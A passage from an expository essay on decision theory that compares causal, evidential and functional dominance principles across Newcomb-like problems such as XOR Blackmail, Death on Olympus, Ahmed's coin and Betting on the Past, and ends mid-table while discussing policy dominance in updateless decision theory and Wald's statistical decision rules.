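Yudkowsky and Soares give a stricter condition, under which evidential decision theory agrees as well. The act must cause every correlation between itself and the rest of the world, excluding the procedure that produces it. The smoking lesion problem violates this condition, because the lesion is correlated with smoking but is not an effect of it. Both dominance principles still favour smoking, because neither the lesion nor the cancer depends on the act or on the procedure's output. A causal decision theorist would therefore smoke for the $1,000 that smoking is worth.

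The functional calculation is more complicated because the lesion makes people love smoking, and the agent's desires are among the inputs to her procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore describe two procedures, one for someone who values smoking at $1,000 and one for someone who values it at −$1, and assume that the agent cannot tell which controls her behaviour. She asks what would happen if the smoking-lover's procedure had a different output. If she has the lesion, that procedure is in control, and smoking raises her expected payoff from $10,000 to $11,000. If she doesn't have the lesion, the other procedure is in control and the change makes no difference. Smoking is therefore better by $1,000 times the probability that she has the lesion. It strictly dominates refraining in the causal sense, but only weakly in the functional sense.

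Yudkowsky and Soares think the Smoking Lesion problem is "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. They object that it requires an agent who does not know her own desires. They also consider it unfair to evidential decision theory, because nobody in a population of evidential agents would smoke, so there would be no correlation. In XOR Blackmail, which avoids both difficulties, an evidential agent pays the blackmailer even if she knows herself perfectly.

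The blackmailer sends the letter only if the house has no termites and the owner will pay, or if it has termites and the owner will refuse. The table shows the owner's payoffs calculated in two ways.

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, given that the letter has arrived | −$1,001,000 | −$1,000 |
| Refuse, given that the letter has arrived | −$1,000,000 | $0 |
| Policy of paying if the letter arrives | −$1,000,000 (no letter) | −$1,000 (letter) |
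| Policy of refusing if the letter arrives | −$1,000,000 (letter) | $0 (no letter) |

A causal decision theorist uses the top two rows. Because the owner already has the letter, refusing saves $1,000 in each column and strictly dominates paying. An FDT agent should use the bottom two rows, where refusing only weakly dominates paying and its expected advantage is $1,000 times the probability that there are no termites. If the owner initially thought the rumour had a 10% chance of being true, she should still refuse, but refusing is worth $900 more than paying, not $1,000 as in Levinstein and Soares's equations.

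XOR Blackmail also shows that the two principles can agree when the condition for guaranteed agreement fails. The condition fails here because the output affects the letter's arrival through the forecast, not through the act. Suppose the owner refuses to pay. A causal decision theorist says that if she had paid, the letter would still have come, which means that an infallible predictor would have made a mistake. An FDT agent says that the letter would not have come. The two can still agree about what to do, because they agree that nothing the owner decides affects the termites.

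### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The two principles can favour opposite options when a large part of the payoff depends on the forecast or something like it. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect, knowing that they both reason in the same way. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

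In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent's choice has no causal effect on her twin's, so a causal decision theorist can hold the twin's choice fixed. Defecting then pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does, so it strictly dominates cooperating. An FDT agent cannot hold the twin's choice fixed, because both choices are outputs of the same function. If the twin is an exact copy, the agent compares only two outcomes, $1,000,000 for cooperating and $1,000 for defecting, so cooperating functionally dominates.

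If the twin only approximates her, the FDT agent can't use this dominance argument, just as she can't in Newcomb's problem when the predictor can err. She should then cooperate if the probability that the choices match is above the same threshold, 0.5005. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure, with the twin's cooperation corresponding to the full box.

Causal decision theorists can accept that a pair of cooperators does better than a pair of defectors, but they deny that this makes defecting a mistake, because the two pairs had different opportunities. In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu recounts James Joyce's version of this reply for Newcomb's problem, which is that one-boxers and two-boxers have different options. Similarly, an agent whose twin defects can get $1,000 by defecting or nothing by cooperating, while an agent whose twin cooperates can get $1,001,000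 by defecting or $1,000,000 by cooperating. In both cases, the agent gets $1,000 more by defecting.

This is a good reply if the twin's choice is part of the agent's situation. An FDT agent denies that it is, for the same reason she denies that the contents of box B are part of her situation. The twin example therefore adds little for someone undecided about Newcomb's problem, except that it requires only two people who think alike instead of an uncannily accurate predictor.

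### Death in Damascus and Death on Olympus

Levinstein and Soares look for cases in which people's judgements are less divided. They begin with a version of Death in Damascus, a problem that Gibbard and Harper made famous. Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already chosen a city based on a perfect prediction of where she will be, and cannot change his mind. The agent can stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. She values survival at $1,000, and she survives only if she and Death are in different cities.

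Neither option causally dominates the other, because fleeing is better if Death is in Damascus and staying is better if he is in Aleppo. A causal decision theorist therefore needs a probability for Death's location, which depends on what she expects to do. If she is 90% confident that she will stay, the expected utility is 100 for staying and 899 for fleeing. But as she becomes persuaded to flee, she becomes more confident that Death is in Aleppo, which makes staying look better. In Joyce's account, she revises her beliefs until the two options are equally good, which happens when she is 50.05% confident that she will stay. She may then choose either option, so she may pay $1 to flee to Aleppo and die there.

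In Death in Damascus, an FDT agent expects to die wherever she goes, so she compares 0 for staying with −1 for fleeing. Staying therefore functionally dominates, though neither option causally dominates. The reverse happens in Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, where only the causal principle favours an option. Philosophers have proposed several treatments of the instability of causal deliberation in Death in Damascus. Khan's *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) builds on Simon Huttegger's theory of deliberation, which reconciles causal and evidential recommendations.

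Causal and functional dominance conflict directly in Death on Olympus. Travel to Aleppo is now free, and the agent has a third option: she can pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies there, she talks to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her. Dying on Olympus is therefore worth a net $500, while surviving there is worth −$1.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
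| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Each city is better than Olympus in every column, so both strictly dominate climbing in the causal sense. But Death always goes where the agent goes, so an agent who chooses either city gets 0 and one who climbs gets 500. Climbing therefore functionally dominates both cities. If Death sometimes errs, climbing no longer functionally dominates them, but it still has the highest expected utility by the functional calculation as long as Death is right more than about two-thirds of the time.

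This case is harder for causal decision theorists to escape than Death in Damascus, because the result does not depend on how they handle unstable choices. Levinstein and Soares say that every standard version of causal decision theory rules out climbing. The one possible exception they know of is Wolfgang Spohn's version, which also recommends one-boxing.

A causal decision theorist can reply that if the climber is about to climb, Death is almost certainly waiting on the mountain, so she is paying $1,001 to meet him when she could live forever by staying at home for free. This reply has some merit, but Joyce's point about different options helps less here than it did with the twins. A defector whose twin defects has done as well as she could. But even if we hold Death's location fixed, as the causalist asks, an agent who dies in Aleppo falls 1,000 short of what she would have got by staying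 in Damascus, while the climber falls only 500 short of the best she could have done.

Without Damascus, an agent who met Death in Aleppo could have done no better, since climbing Olympus would have left her with −1. The problem would then have the same structure as Newcomb's, and Joyce's reply would be as good as it is there. With both cities available, an agent who goes to either one expects to wish she had gone to the other, whereas a two-boxer never regrets her choice. A causal decision theorist who is tempted to climb Olympus but not to take one box can cite this difference.

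### Ahmed's coin

Arif Ahmed's Random Coin problem (2014) gives the agent a chance of escaping Death. She can go to either city for free, or buy a coin for $1 and let a toss decide where she goes. Death can predict whether she will buy the coin but not how it will land. If she does not buy it, he predicts her destination perfectly. The following table uses Levinstein and Soares's figures.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus |
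|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 |
| Buy the coin | 499 | 499 |

Each 499 is the average of the toss's two outcomes, 999 if the agent survives and −1 if she dies. Neither city dominates the coin, because each is worse than the coin in one column. But a mixture that sends her to each city with probability one half averages 500 in both columns, so it strictly dominates the coin if we compare average payoffs.

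A causal decision theorist will not buy the coin, whatever she believes about Death's location. The causal expected utilities of the two cities add up to 1,000, so at least one of them is 500 or more, while the coin's is 499. Yet she is certain to die if she declines the coin, and has an even chance of living if she buys it. An FDT agent buys it, because 499 is better than 0. She has no dominance argument for doing so, since an unlucky toss costs her a dollar and she dies anyway.

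The obvious causalist response is that she shouldn't pay to randomise when she can do it for free. William Harper thought that an agent in this position would reason herself into becoming a chance device, equally likely to go to either city. If Death cannot predict the result, she has the same chance of survival as a buyer and keeps her dollar. Lu adds that she could flip a coin of her own. But Levinstein and Soares stipulate that Death can predict the result of any randomising she does in her head. Randomising that way then has a causal expected utility of 500, but she is sure to die if she relies on it.

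Lu doubts that this stipulation makes sense, because if the agent's reasoning ends in a tie, Death can learn only that there is a tie, even from a perfect simulation of her reasoning. This argument seems incomplete, because something must break the tie. It may be a process in her brain that she knows nothing about, and Death might be able to predict that process without being able to predict the coin.

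Wolfgang Schwarz considers all four combinations in a blog post that shares its title with Ahmed's paper, *Dicing with death*. If Death cannot predict how the agent's indecision will be resolved, a causal agent does at least as well as an evidential one and saves the fee. If Death can predict both her indecision and the coin, both agents die. The causal agent seems to do worse only when Death can predict the indecision but not the coin. Schwarz argues that she should not remain undecided here, because she knows that indecision means death. But she cannot settle on the coin either, because if she were certain that she would toss it, she would have no idea where Death was, and going straight to Aleppo would give her the same chance of survival without the fee.

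Schwarz concludes that causal decision theory may endorse none of the agent's options, which he calls "a little awkward". To make this easier to accept, he asks us to imagine that using the coin means losing both arms. Someone who expected to use it might well reconsider, since she believes she could have the same chance of survival and keep her arms. Perhaps people favour the coin because they see that the cities are bad choices and assume that some option must be rational. Still, Schwarz allows that choosing the coin is the best of the states in which she might end up, even though none of them is stable, and this concedes much of what Ahmed's example was meant to show.

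Lu defends the refusal more directly, with two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of shots. The kicker has a gadget that randomizes the direction of the shot but leaves a small scar. In the first case, the goalkeeper watches the kicker's muscles and face until the last moment. Using the gadget deprives him of information, so a causal decision theorist will use it. In the second case, he picks a side as soon as the kicker walks onto the pitch, and then shuts his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget is useless in this case, and that Ahmed's coin is useless for the same reason, because Death has already made his choice.

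But if the goalkeeper saves 99% of ordinary shots with his eyes shut, kickers who use the gadget will score about half the time and other kickers will almost never score. Anyone who wants to buy Ahmed's coin will probably want to use the gadget too. The example makes the causal reasoning vivid but gives someone who rejects it no independent reason to accept it.

### How far do the intuitions carry over?

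Levinstein and Soares use these cases to argue only indirectly for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. They say that intuitions about the problem are so divided that it "cannot be counted as dispositive". They argue that the clearer cases support FDT, and that if FDT became the consensus theory, one-boxing should become the consensus too. This argument depends on the claim that no rival theory fits the clearer cases and still recommends two-boxing.

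Kment holds in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that Newcomb cases support causal decision theory, that Ahmed's examples support evidential decision theory, and that we need a new account to get them all right. Gallow proposes a revised causal theory in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*. On this theory, the agent considers what she learns from her choice about how much good it will do, but ignores what she learns from it about how good things already were. The theory recommends two-boxing, but in some unusual cases it ranks a causally dominated act highest. Gallow counts this as a virtue because some dominated acts seem rational.

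Buying the coin is the easiest case to combine with two-boxing, because no single act causally dominates it. Someone could buy the coin and still insist that an agent should never choose an act that another available act causally dominates. Levinstein and Soares allow that some version of causal decision theory might recommend buying the coin. But anyone who thinks climbing Olympus is rational has to give up causal dominance as an exceptionless rule, and with it the usual argument for taking both boxes.

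She does not have to give up two-boxing. Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?* rejects the causal dominance principle on the basis of other examples and defends two-boxing without it, by linking rational choice to what would actually turn out best and to whether the agent can be guided by it. In Newcomb's problem, the agent knows which option would leave her with the most money. On the way to Olympus, she knows that climbing is not the best option, but she cannot tell which city is best. That is a plausible reason to treat the cases differently.

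Two-boxers can also appeal to intuitions. *Tournament Decision Theory* cites medical cases with a structure similar to Newcomb's, in which intuitions are "unequivocally in favor of CDT". These cases do make evidential decision theory look bad, but they do not favor CDT over FDT, because an FDT agent also ignores the gene or lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even a causal agent would treat the two kinds of case differently if she could commit herself early enough. She would gladly bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor made a forecast, but she would see no point in binding herself not to smoke before the cancer developed. She can explain this difference causally, since an early commitment would cause the forecast and a later choice would not.

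The predictor's reliability also matters. Death's predictions are perfect or nearly so, which makes it hard to take seriously the cells of the table where the agent escapes. In Gallow's version of Newcomb's problem, the producers of a game show use software to predict, from a contestant's social media accounts, whether she will open one door or two. The software is 51% reliable, and the second door hides a guaranteed $10,000. An evidential decision theorist still opens only one door, because the expected payoff is $510,000 for opening one and $500,000 for opening both. Gallow thinks it is easy to see that the contestant should open both, and many people who would climb Olympus might agree. An FDT agent might also open both, if the software does not track how the contestant decides.

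## Is causal dominance a neutral test of decision theories?

Causal decision theorists often present the dominance argument for two-boxing as one that people should accept before they choose a decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it only restates causal decision theory's own way of assessing options, which is to vary the act and hold fixed whatever the act does not cause. If so, the argument gives someone who doubts the theory no reason to accept it. Causalists also argue, without mentioning dominance, that the agent would take both boxes if she could see what was in them, and that taking both in fact pays more than taking one. An FDT agent can resist both of these arguments more easily than an evidential agent can.

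### The charge of circularity

Spencer and Wells, both two-boxers, agree that neither side can settle the dispute by citing its own formula for expected utility, since the other side rejects that formula. The dominance argument is attractive because it seems to need no formula. But under unrestricted dominance reasoning, a student should not study, so the principle needs a condition on the states, and the usual condition is causal. *Timeless Decision Theory*, in which Yudkowsky developed a forerunner of FDT, includes this condition in the principle itself, which applies to a state only if "our choice cannot causally affect" it.

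Causal decision theory entails causal dominance, but this alone does not make the argument from causal dominance circular. A principle that follows from a theory supports the theory if the principle is more obvious, and many people think causal dominance is more obvious than causal decision theory. Spencer and Wells note that game theory textbooks forbid strictly dominated strategies and that many experts in decision theory treat the ban as sacrosanct.

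The causal condition also has some support from outside Newcomb's problem. In Nozick's disease case, it would be absurd to give up graduate school to get better news about one's genes, which is a good reason to require causal rather than probabilistic independence. This counts against evidential decision theory but not against FDT, on which the gene is also irrelevant to the choice. The exam case doesn't favour the causal condition over the functional one, since passing depends on the student's procedure as well as on his act. Someone who accepts dominance reasoning because of ordinary cases like these has equal reason to accept the functional version. So Yudkowsky and Soares's charge seems right as a defence of FDT, but an evidential decision theorist who makes the same charge still has to answer the disease case.

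### What a better-informed agent would choose

Kment sets out the argument from full information, which goes back to Nozick's original essay. If the agent knew what was in box B, whether a million dollars or nothing, she would know that taking both boxes paid more. So she can be sure, without looking, that she would take both boxes if she had looked. It seems plausible that she should now do what she knows she would do with more information. A friend who could see into the box and wanted the agent to leave with as much money as possible would also hope that she took both, whatever the box held.

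An evidential agent would take both boxes after looking inside. Once she has seen the million, her choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there, so she compares $1,001,000 for both boxes with $1,000,000 for one. If she sees an empty box, she compares $1,000 with nothing. Yet she takes only one box if she can't see inside. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about what she finally does, she expects $11,000 if she looks, because she will then take both boxes, and $990,000 if she doesn't. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking. Yudkowsky and Soares count it as an advantage of FDT that its followers never assign a negative value to information.

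The evidential agent can reply that she has no reason to defer to her better-informed self, because her own choice is still evidence about what is in the box and her better-informed self's choice would not be. She would rather take one box and disappoint a friend who sees a million dollars in it than take both and please a friend who sees that it is empty. But the man in the disease case could use the same reply to ignore a friend who had read his genetic test and hoped, whatever it showed, that he would go to graduate school. If the evidentialist uses the tickle defence to avoid that result, she loses her reason for taking only one box.

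An FDT agent can deny that she would take both boxes whatever she saw. Suppose the predictor knows that she will look and bases the forecast on what she would do if she saw the million. The FDT agent then leaves the $1,000 behind even when she sees the million, because if her procedure's output in that situation were to take both boxes, she would probably have found the box empty. The argument from full information therefore fails at its first step. The causalist will think leaving behind $1,000 she can see is worse than the conclusion the FDT agent was trying to avoid, but that is a separate objection to her policy.

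This answer works only if the predictor has taken the look into account. Suppose instead that the predictor modelled only what the agent would do with the box closed, but the lid slips and she glimpses what is inside. If her procedure can treat the two situations differently, her response to the glimpse does not affect the forecast, and her best policy is to take one box if it stays closed and both if the lid slips. Like the evidential agent, she would take both boxes whatever she saw inside, so she has to deny that she should defer to the self who has seen it.

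An FDT agent has a better reason than the evidential agent to deny this. The forecast depends on what her decision procedure returns when the box is closed, not on what it returns when the lid slips, so the second output is a poor guide to the first. In the disease case, whether the man has the gene depends neither on the choice he makes without knowing the test result nor on the choice he would make after reading it. An FDT agent can therefore defer to the friend with the test results but not to the friend behind the box.

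The one-boxer can also grant that a friend who sees inside the opaque box hopes she will take both boxes. But if her decision procedure selected whatever such a friend would hope for, the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. The causalist will answer that the friend can see what is in the box and so does not care what would have been in it. They are then disagreeing again about whether the agent may hold the contents fixed, which the argument was supposed to settle.

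### Two-boxers who reject causal dominance

Spencer and Wells's first counterexample to causal dominance involves a firefighter who can enter a burning building by one of three doors. On the way, she calculates the causal expected utility of using each door and writes the results on a card, which she then loses. She remembers that the middle door scored 9 and that the other two scored 10 and 0, but not which scored which. Everyone inside will die if she stops to recalculate. She should clearly use the middle door. Now suppose that the door on the right, which scored 10, causally dominates the other two, though she has not had time to work this out. She should still use the middle door, so it can be rational to choose a causally dominated option.

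A defender of the principle can reasonably reply that it was meant only for agents who can recognise the dominance. Spencer and Wells therefore add a case in which the agent knows her own beliefs and desires and makes no logical mistakes. She presses a white or black button, with either hand, and receives the contents of the box of the same colour. One box is empty and the other contains $100, which a predictor called the Semi-Frustrater has tried to put in the box she will not choose. The Semi-Frustrater scanned only half of her brain, and is 90% reliable about right-handed presses but only 50% reliable about left-handed ones. She receives an extra $5 if she uses her right hand.

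| | The $100 is in the white box | The $100 is in the black box |
|---|---|---|
| White button, right hand | $105 | $5 |
| White button, left hand | $100 | $0 |
| Black button, right hand | $5 | $105 |
| Black button, left hand | $0 | $100 |

For each button, using the right hand pays $5 more in both columns, so it strictly dominates using the left. But someone who uses her right hand finds the $100 only one time in ten, for an average of 0.1 × $105 + 0.9 × $5 = $15. Someone who uses her left hand finds it half the time, for an average of $50. Spencer and Wells hold that the agent is rationally required to use her left hand. An evidential agent would use her left hand, as would an FDT agent if the brain scan works by modelling her decision procedure.

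Spencer and Wells deny that this is just Newcomb's problem again, although in both cases the people who choose the dominated option end up richer. They argue, much as Joyce does, that one-boxers end up richer because they had more money in front of them, whereas everyone who faces the Semi-Frustrater chooses in a room that contains exactly $105. They put more weight on a difference in what the agent can know. A two-boxer can be confident both that she will take both boxes and that doing so has the highest causal expected utility. But if someone facing the Semi-Frustrater becomes confident that she will press the white button with her right hand, she also becomes confident that the money is in the black box.

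This explains why she cannot identify the best of her four options, but not why she should ignore a comparison she can make. If she is about to press the white button with her left hand, she knows she would get $5 more by pressing it with her right. Ahmed's principle forbids that choice, because it counts an option as irrational if the agent knows that some identifiable alternative would have left her better off in her actual situation. Spencer and Wells reject the principle and offer the Semi-Frustrater as a counterexample. A causalist who finds the principle obvious will use her right hand and accept the lower average.

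Whoever is right about the buttons, not all two-boxers accept causal dominance. A causalist could instead accept a weaker principle, which requires an agent to choose an option if it causally dominates all the others. This principle still requires two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but it requires nothing in the Semi-Frustrater's game, where no option causally dominates all the others. Spencer and Wells think the weaker principle holds for any agent without logical limitations, but they derive it from a different principle, on which they also base their own argument for two-boxing.

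### The option that would actually pay more

The *actual value* of an option is the value of the outcome that would result if the agent chose it. Spencer and Wells hold that an agent objectively ought to choose the option with the highest actual value, but that what she rationally ought to do can differ if she lacks information. In one of their examples, the agent must choose one of three opaque boxes. She knows that the middle box contains $9 and that the other two contain $0 and $10, but not which is which. If the $10 is in the right-hand box, she objectively ought to take that box, but it would be rational to take the middle one.

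Spencer and Wells connect the two through the idea of guidance. On their account, actual value can guide an agent's choice only if she is in a position to know which option has the highest actual value, and would still be in that position on the supposition that she chose it. Suppose four boxes stand in a row. The two in the middle are transparent and contain $9 each, and the two at the ends are opaque. A reliable predictor has put $10 in the end box on the opposite side from the box it predicted the agent would choose, and left the other end box empty. The agent expects to take the middle-left box, so she may know that the $10 is at the far right. But if she decided to take the far-right box, she would have reason to think the predictor had foreseen this and put the money at the far left. Spencer and Wells think she should take one of the $9 boxes.

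In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the agent can decide to take both boxes and still know that doing so would get her $1,000 more than one-boxing, though she does not know whether she would get $1,000 or $1,001,000. Spencer and Wells conclude that she is rationally required to take both. Their argument does not use expected utility. Their own counterexamples do not refute it, because nobody facing the Semi-Frustrater can have stable knowledge of which option is best.

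A one-boxer who wants to resist this argument has to deny that actual value determines what the agent objectively ought to do. Spencer and Wells discuss an alternative that Ahmed suggested to them, which they call *e-actual value*. The actual value of an option is what the agent would expect from it if she learnt every fact that is causally independent of her choice. Its e-actual value is what she would expect if she instead learnt every fact that is probabilistically independent of her choice.

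In Newcomb's problem, an agent who learned the causally independent facts would know what is in box B, and one who learned the probabilistically independent facts would know whether the forecast is correct. These are the states in Nozick's two tables. If the forecast is correct, one-boxing has an e-actual value of $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. So if the predictor is reliable enough for the agent to know that the forecast is correct, she can know that one-boxing has the highest e-actual value, and choosing one box would not undermine that knowledge. An argument just like Spencer and Wells's then leads to one-boxing. The original argument applies more widely, because it works however unreliable the predictor is, but neither argument can persuade someone who rejects its choice of facts.

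Spencer and Wells offer reasons to prefer actual value that do not come from Newcomb's problem. In a game they call the Frustrater, the agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two opaque boxes, A and B, that contain $100 between them. If a reliable predictor foresaw that she would take one of the boxes, the other contains the whole $100. If the predictor foresaw that she would take the envelope, each box contains $50. A standard causal decision theorist never takes the envelope, because at least one of the boxes must have an expected utility of 50 or more. She refuses Ahmed's coin for the same reason. Spencer and Wells think she should take the envelope. They compare her to a commuter who can take a ferry or one of two highways home. The commuter knows that one highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is far slower. She also knows that other commuters think as she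 does, so whichever highway she picks is probably the slow one.

Suppose the $100 is in box A. It seems clear to Spencer and Wells that the agent objectively ought to take box A, even though she cannot know this and would be rational to take the envelope. But the envelope has the highest e-actual value, because every fact about the contents of the boxes is correlated with her choice. They also return to the case of three boxes, where one holds $9 and each of the others holds either $0 or $10. Suppose the agent thinks she is slightly intuitive, so that picking a box is weak evidence that it holds the $10. The location of the $10 is then no longer probabilistically independent of her choice, and the $9 box has the highest e-actual value wherever the $10 is.

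An FDT agent could define a third quantity, which is what she would expect from an option if she learnt every fact that does not subjunctively depend on her procedure's output. This avoids the problem about intuition because, although her hunch may track the money, the money's location does not depend on what her procedure returns. The facts she would learn therefore include which box holds the $10. The Frustrater is harder for her because the contents of the boxes in that case do depend on her procedure. She has to say that the envelope is objectively best even though $100 is in box A.

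That is uncomfortable, and it gives actual value some support that doesn't depend on wanting to defend two-boxing, since Spencer and Wells and their one-boxing opponents all take the envelope. But the FDT agent can accept the ordinary claim that she would have got $100 if she had taken box A. She denies only that a choice should aim at what is best in that sense. Spencer and Wells call it "virtually undeniable" that an agent should maximise actual value when it can guide her. The FDT agent denies this for the same reason she rejects causal dominance.

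### Betting on the past

Ahmed's Betting on the Past, a problem that involves no predictor and no copy of the agent, poses the most serious challenge to the causalist's two independent arguments. In Kment's presentation, an agent is certain that the laws of nature and the state of the world at any time together determine everything that happens later. She can raise her arm or not, and either choice commits her to a bet on P, the claim that yesterday's state of the world and the actual laws together guarantee that she does not raise it.

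| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Do not raise arm | $1 | −$10 |

The agent cannot influence yesterday's state or the laws, so P is causally independent of her choice. Raising her arm pays $9 more in each column and is therefore causally dominant. But if she raises it, P is false and she loses $1, and if she does not, P is true and she wins $1. Ahmed and Kment both think she should keep her arm down. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% predictor, a two-boxer has a small chance of getting the $1,001,000, whereas here the agent is certain that nobody will collect the $10.

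If Ahmed and Kment are right, this is also a problem for the argument from full information. Someone who learnt that P was true would rather gain $10 than $1, and someone who learnt that P was false would rather lose $1 than $10, so the argument favours raising the arm. Anyone who learns whether P is true also learns what she will do, so a causalist could reply that the argument applies only to information that leaves the agent's choice open. That restriction seems reasonable, and it would preserve the argument for Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, but not with an infallible one.

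The argument from actual value has a similar difficulty. Spencer and Wells interpret "the outcome that would result" as holding the past fixed. On that reading, the agent knows that raising her arm would leave her $9 better off than keeping it down, and she will still know this if she decides to raise it. Their principle therefore requires her to make a bet she is certain to lose. Raising her arm also causally dominates her only alternative, so the weaker dominance principle, which the Semi-Frustrater case did not undermine, faces the same problem.

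A causalist could accept this result and raise her arm, or she could blame the account of counterfactuals behind it. On David Lewis's account, if an agent in a deterministic world had acted differently, the past would have been the same until about the time of the act, when a small breach of the laws would have occurred. Suppose an agent is confident of some deterministic theory, is asked whether it is correct, and wants only to answer truthfully. If the theory is correct and she says yes, then had she said no, something would have violated the theory, and "no" would have been the true answer. So "no" would be true whenever "yes" would be, and the causal calculation can never rank "yes" higher, which is a strange consequence for someone confident of the theory.

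Some philosophers would instead hold the laws fixed and let the past be slightly different. This gives the intuitive answers in both cases, but Kment shows that the same problem arises with a slightly different bet. The payoffs are the same, but P now concerns whether the laws, whatever they are, would guarantee that the agent keeps her arm down given the particular state the world was actually in yesterday. Someone who holds the laws fixed must also hold P's truth value fixed, so raising the arm is again $9 better in each column.

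Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, generalizes the challenge. He asks whether someone confident of a deterministic theory must affirm it, and whether someone facing a choice like Newcomb's must take the causally dominant option. He argues that no way of supposing that one acts differently both gives the intuitive answer to the first question and recommends two-boxing in a Newcomb problem whose payoffs depend on whether the theory's laws are true.

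One could respond to Ahmed's examples by denying that agents who take determinism seriously face real choices. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, try to avoid this denial by proposing a revision called Selective Causal Decision Theory. It is meant to handle the examples, allow for choice under determinism and still recommend two-boxing in every Newcomb problem. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, thinks it does well on the first two aims but doubts that it recommends two-boxing in every case.

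Kment gives up that last ambition. On his account, an agent should evaluate an option by considering possible situations in which she takes it and everything her decision does not causally affect is as it actually is. She should also assume that such situations exist. If facts beyond her influence determine what she does, they are compatible with only one option, so assuming that they are compatible with raising her arm means assuming that they determine her to raise it. She should treat that assumption as evidence about the past, as an evidential decision theorist would. If those facts leave her choice open, she should follow causal decision theory. If she is unsure whether they do, she should take a weighted average of the two assessments.

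On Kment's theory, the agent in Betting on the Past is certain that her act is determined, so she compares a gain of $1 with a loss of $1 and keeps her arm down. In Newcomb's problem, an agent takes both boxes if she is certain that her choice is not determined, but takes one, as an evidential decision theorist would, if she is certain that it is. Kment therefore rejects the causal dominance principle and defends a restricted version that is consistent with his theory. He does not rely on subjunctive dependence, but on his account the causal independence of the box's contents is not enough to show that an agent should take both boxes.

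## What does dominance say about whole policies?

*Policy dominance* is statewise dominance between whole policies, where the states do not depend on which policy the agent has. It rules out some behaviour that looks acceptable when an agent considers her responses one at a time. But in the best-known problems with predictors, it leaves at least two serious candidate policies, and the agent needs probabilities to choose between them.

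### From one output to a whole policy

The formula that Yudkowsky and Soares give for FDT evaluates one output at a time. The agent asks what would follow if her procedure returned each possible act for the observation she has actually made, and holds her responses to other observations fixed. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that evaluates whole policies, but set it aside because they think the difference matters only in "certain multi-agent dilemmas".

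The difference emerged in work on updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in August 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. An agent who follows UDT does not revise her probabilities when she observes something. She uses the observation only to work out which of her possible inputs she is responding to. In Dai's original version, described in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, she picks the best output for the input she has received. Dai had assumed that this would automatically produce the best overall strategy. He later found an apparent counterexample, as he writes in a passage quoted in the comments on *UDT1.01*, an article on the theory's history and difficulties.

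In Dai's case, two copies of an agent receive different labels, 1 and 2. They cannot communicate, and each must choose A or B. Each copy gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match, and both care only about the total.

| Policy | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| A on either label | $0 |
| A on label 1, B on label 2 | $20 |
| B on label 1, A on label 2 | $20 |
| B on either label | $0 |

Each of the middle two policies strictly dominates the other two. But a copy who considers only her own output cannot detect this dominance. The copy with label 1 does better with A if the other chooses B, and better with B if the other chooses A, so neither output dominates. If she thinks the other copy is equally likely to choose either letter, the two outputs tie. If both copies break the tie alphabetically, they both choose A and get nothing.

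Dai's revised version, UDT1.1, solves the problem by changing what the agent evaluates. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the two versions formally. In slightly simplified notation:

UDT1: EU(y, given input x) = Σ M(x, y, e) × U(e)

UDT1.1: EU(f) = Σ M(f, e) × U(e)

Here e is a possible history of the world, and M is the probability of that history if the algorithm returned y on input x. In UDT1.1, M is instead the probability of that history if the algorithm implemented the complete mapping f from inputs to outputs. The UDT1.1 calculation does not use the input received, so both copies do the same calculation. Two policies still tie for best, but any fixed rule for breaking ties picks the same policy for both copies. Each copy then looks up what that policy assigns to her label.

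McAllister's definition also allows UDT1 to succeed. M could happen to make the copy with label 1 confident that the other will choose B, and the copy with label 2 confident that the other will choose A. But then the copies coordinate because of these probabilities, and the theory does not explain why they should have these rather than others.

Things can go wrong even without a tie. *UDT1.01* compares an agent's responses in different situations to players in a game who all want the same thing, and notes that such players can settle into one equilibrium when another would be better for all of them. In an invented example, the copies get $10 each if both choose A, $1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If a copy expects the other to choose B and treats that choice as independent of her own, she should choose B too. When both copies reason this way, neither makes a mistake given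 what she expects, but together they follow a policy that "A on either label" strictly dominates.

The example does not need a second copy. Suppose a single agent sees either a 1 or a 2, and a predictor pays her $20 if he judges that she would have chosen the other letter had she seen the other number. If the predictor is perfect, her four policies have the same payoffs as in the table. So Yudkowsky and Soares's footnote is too narrow, unless the predictor's model of the agent counts as another agent.

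### Decision rules in statistics

Statisticians applied dominance to whole rules long before anyone proposed FDT. In the 1940s Abraham Wald began to treat statistical methods as decision rules, which assign an act to each possible set of data. He assessed a rule by its *risk*, its average loss in each state. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule statewise dominates it when we compare risks instead of payoffs.

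Suppose an inspector tests a batch of goods and then has to accept or reject it. A sound batch passes 90% of the time and a faulty one 20% of the time. Accepting a faulty batch or rejecting a sound one costs $100. These invented figures give the following average losses.

| Rule | Sound batch | Faulty batch |
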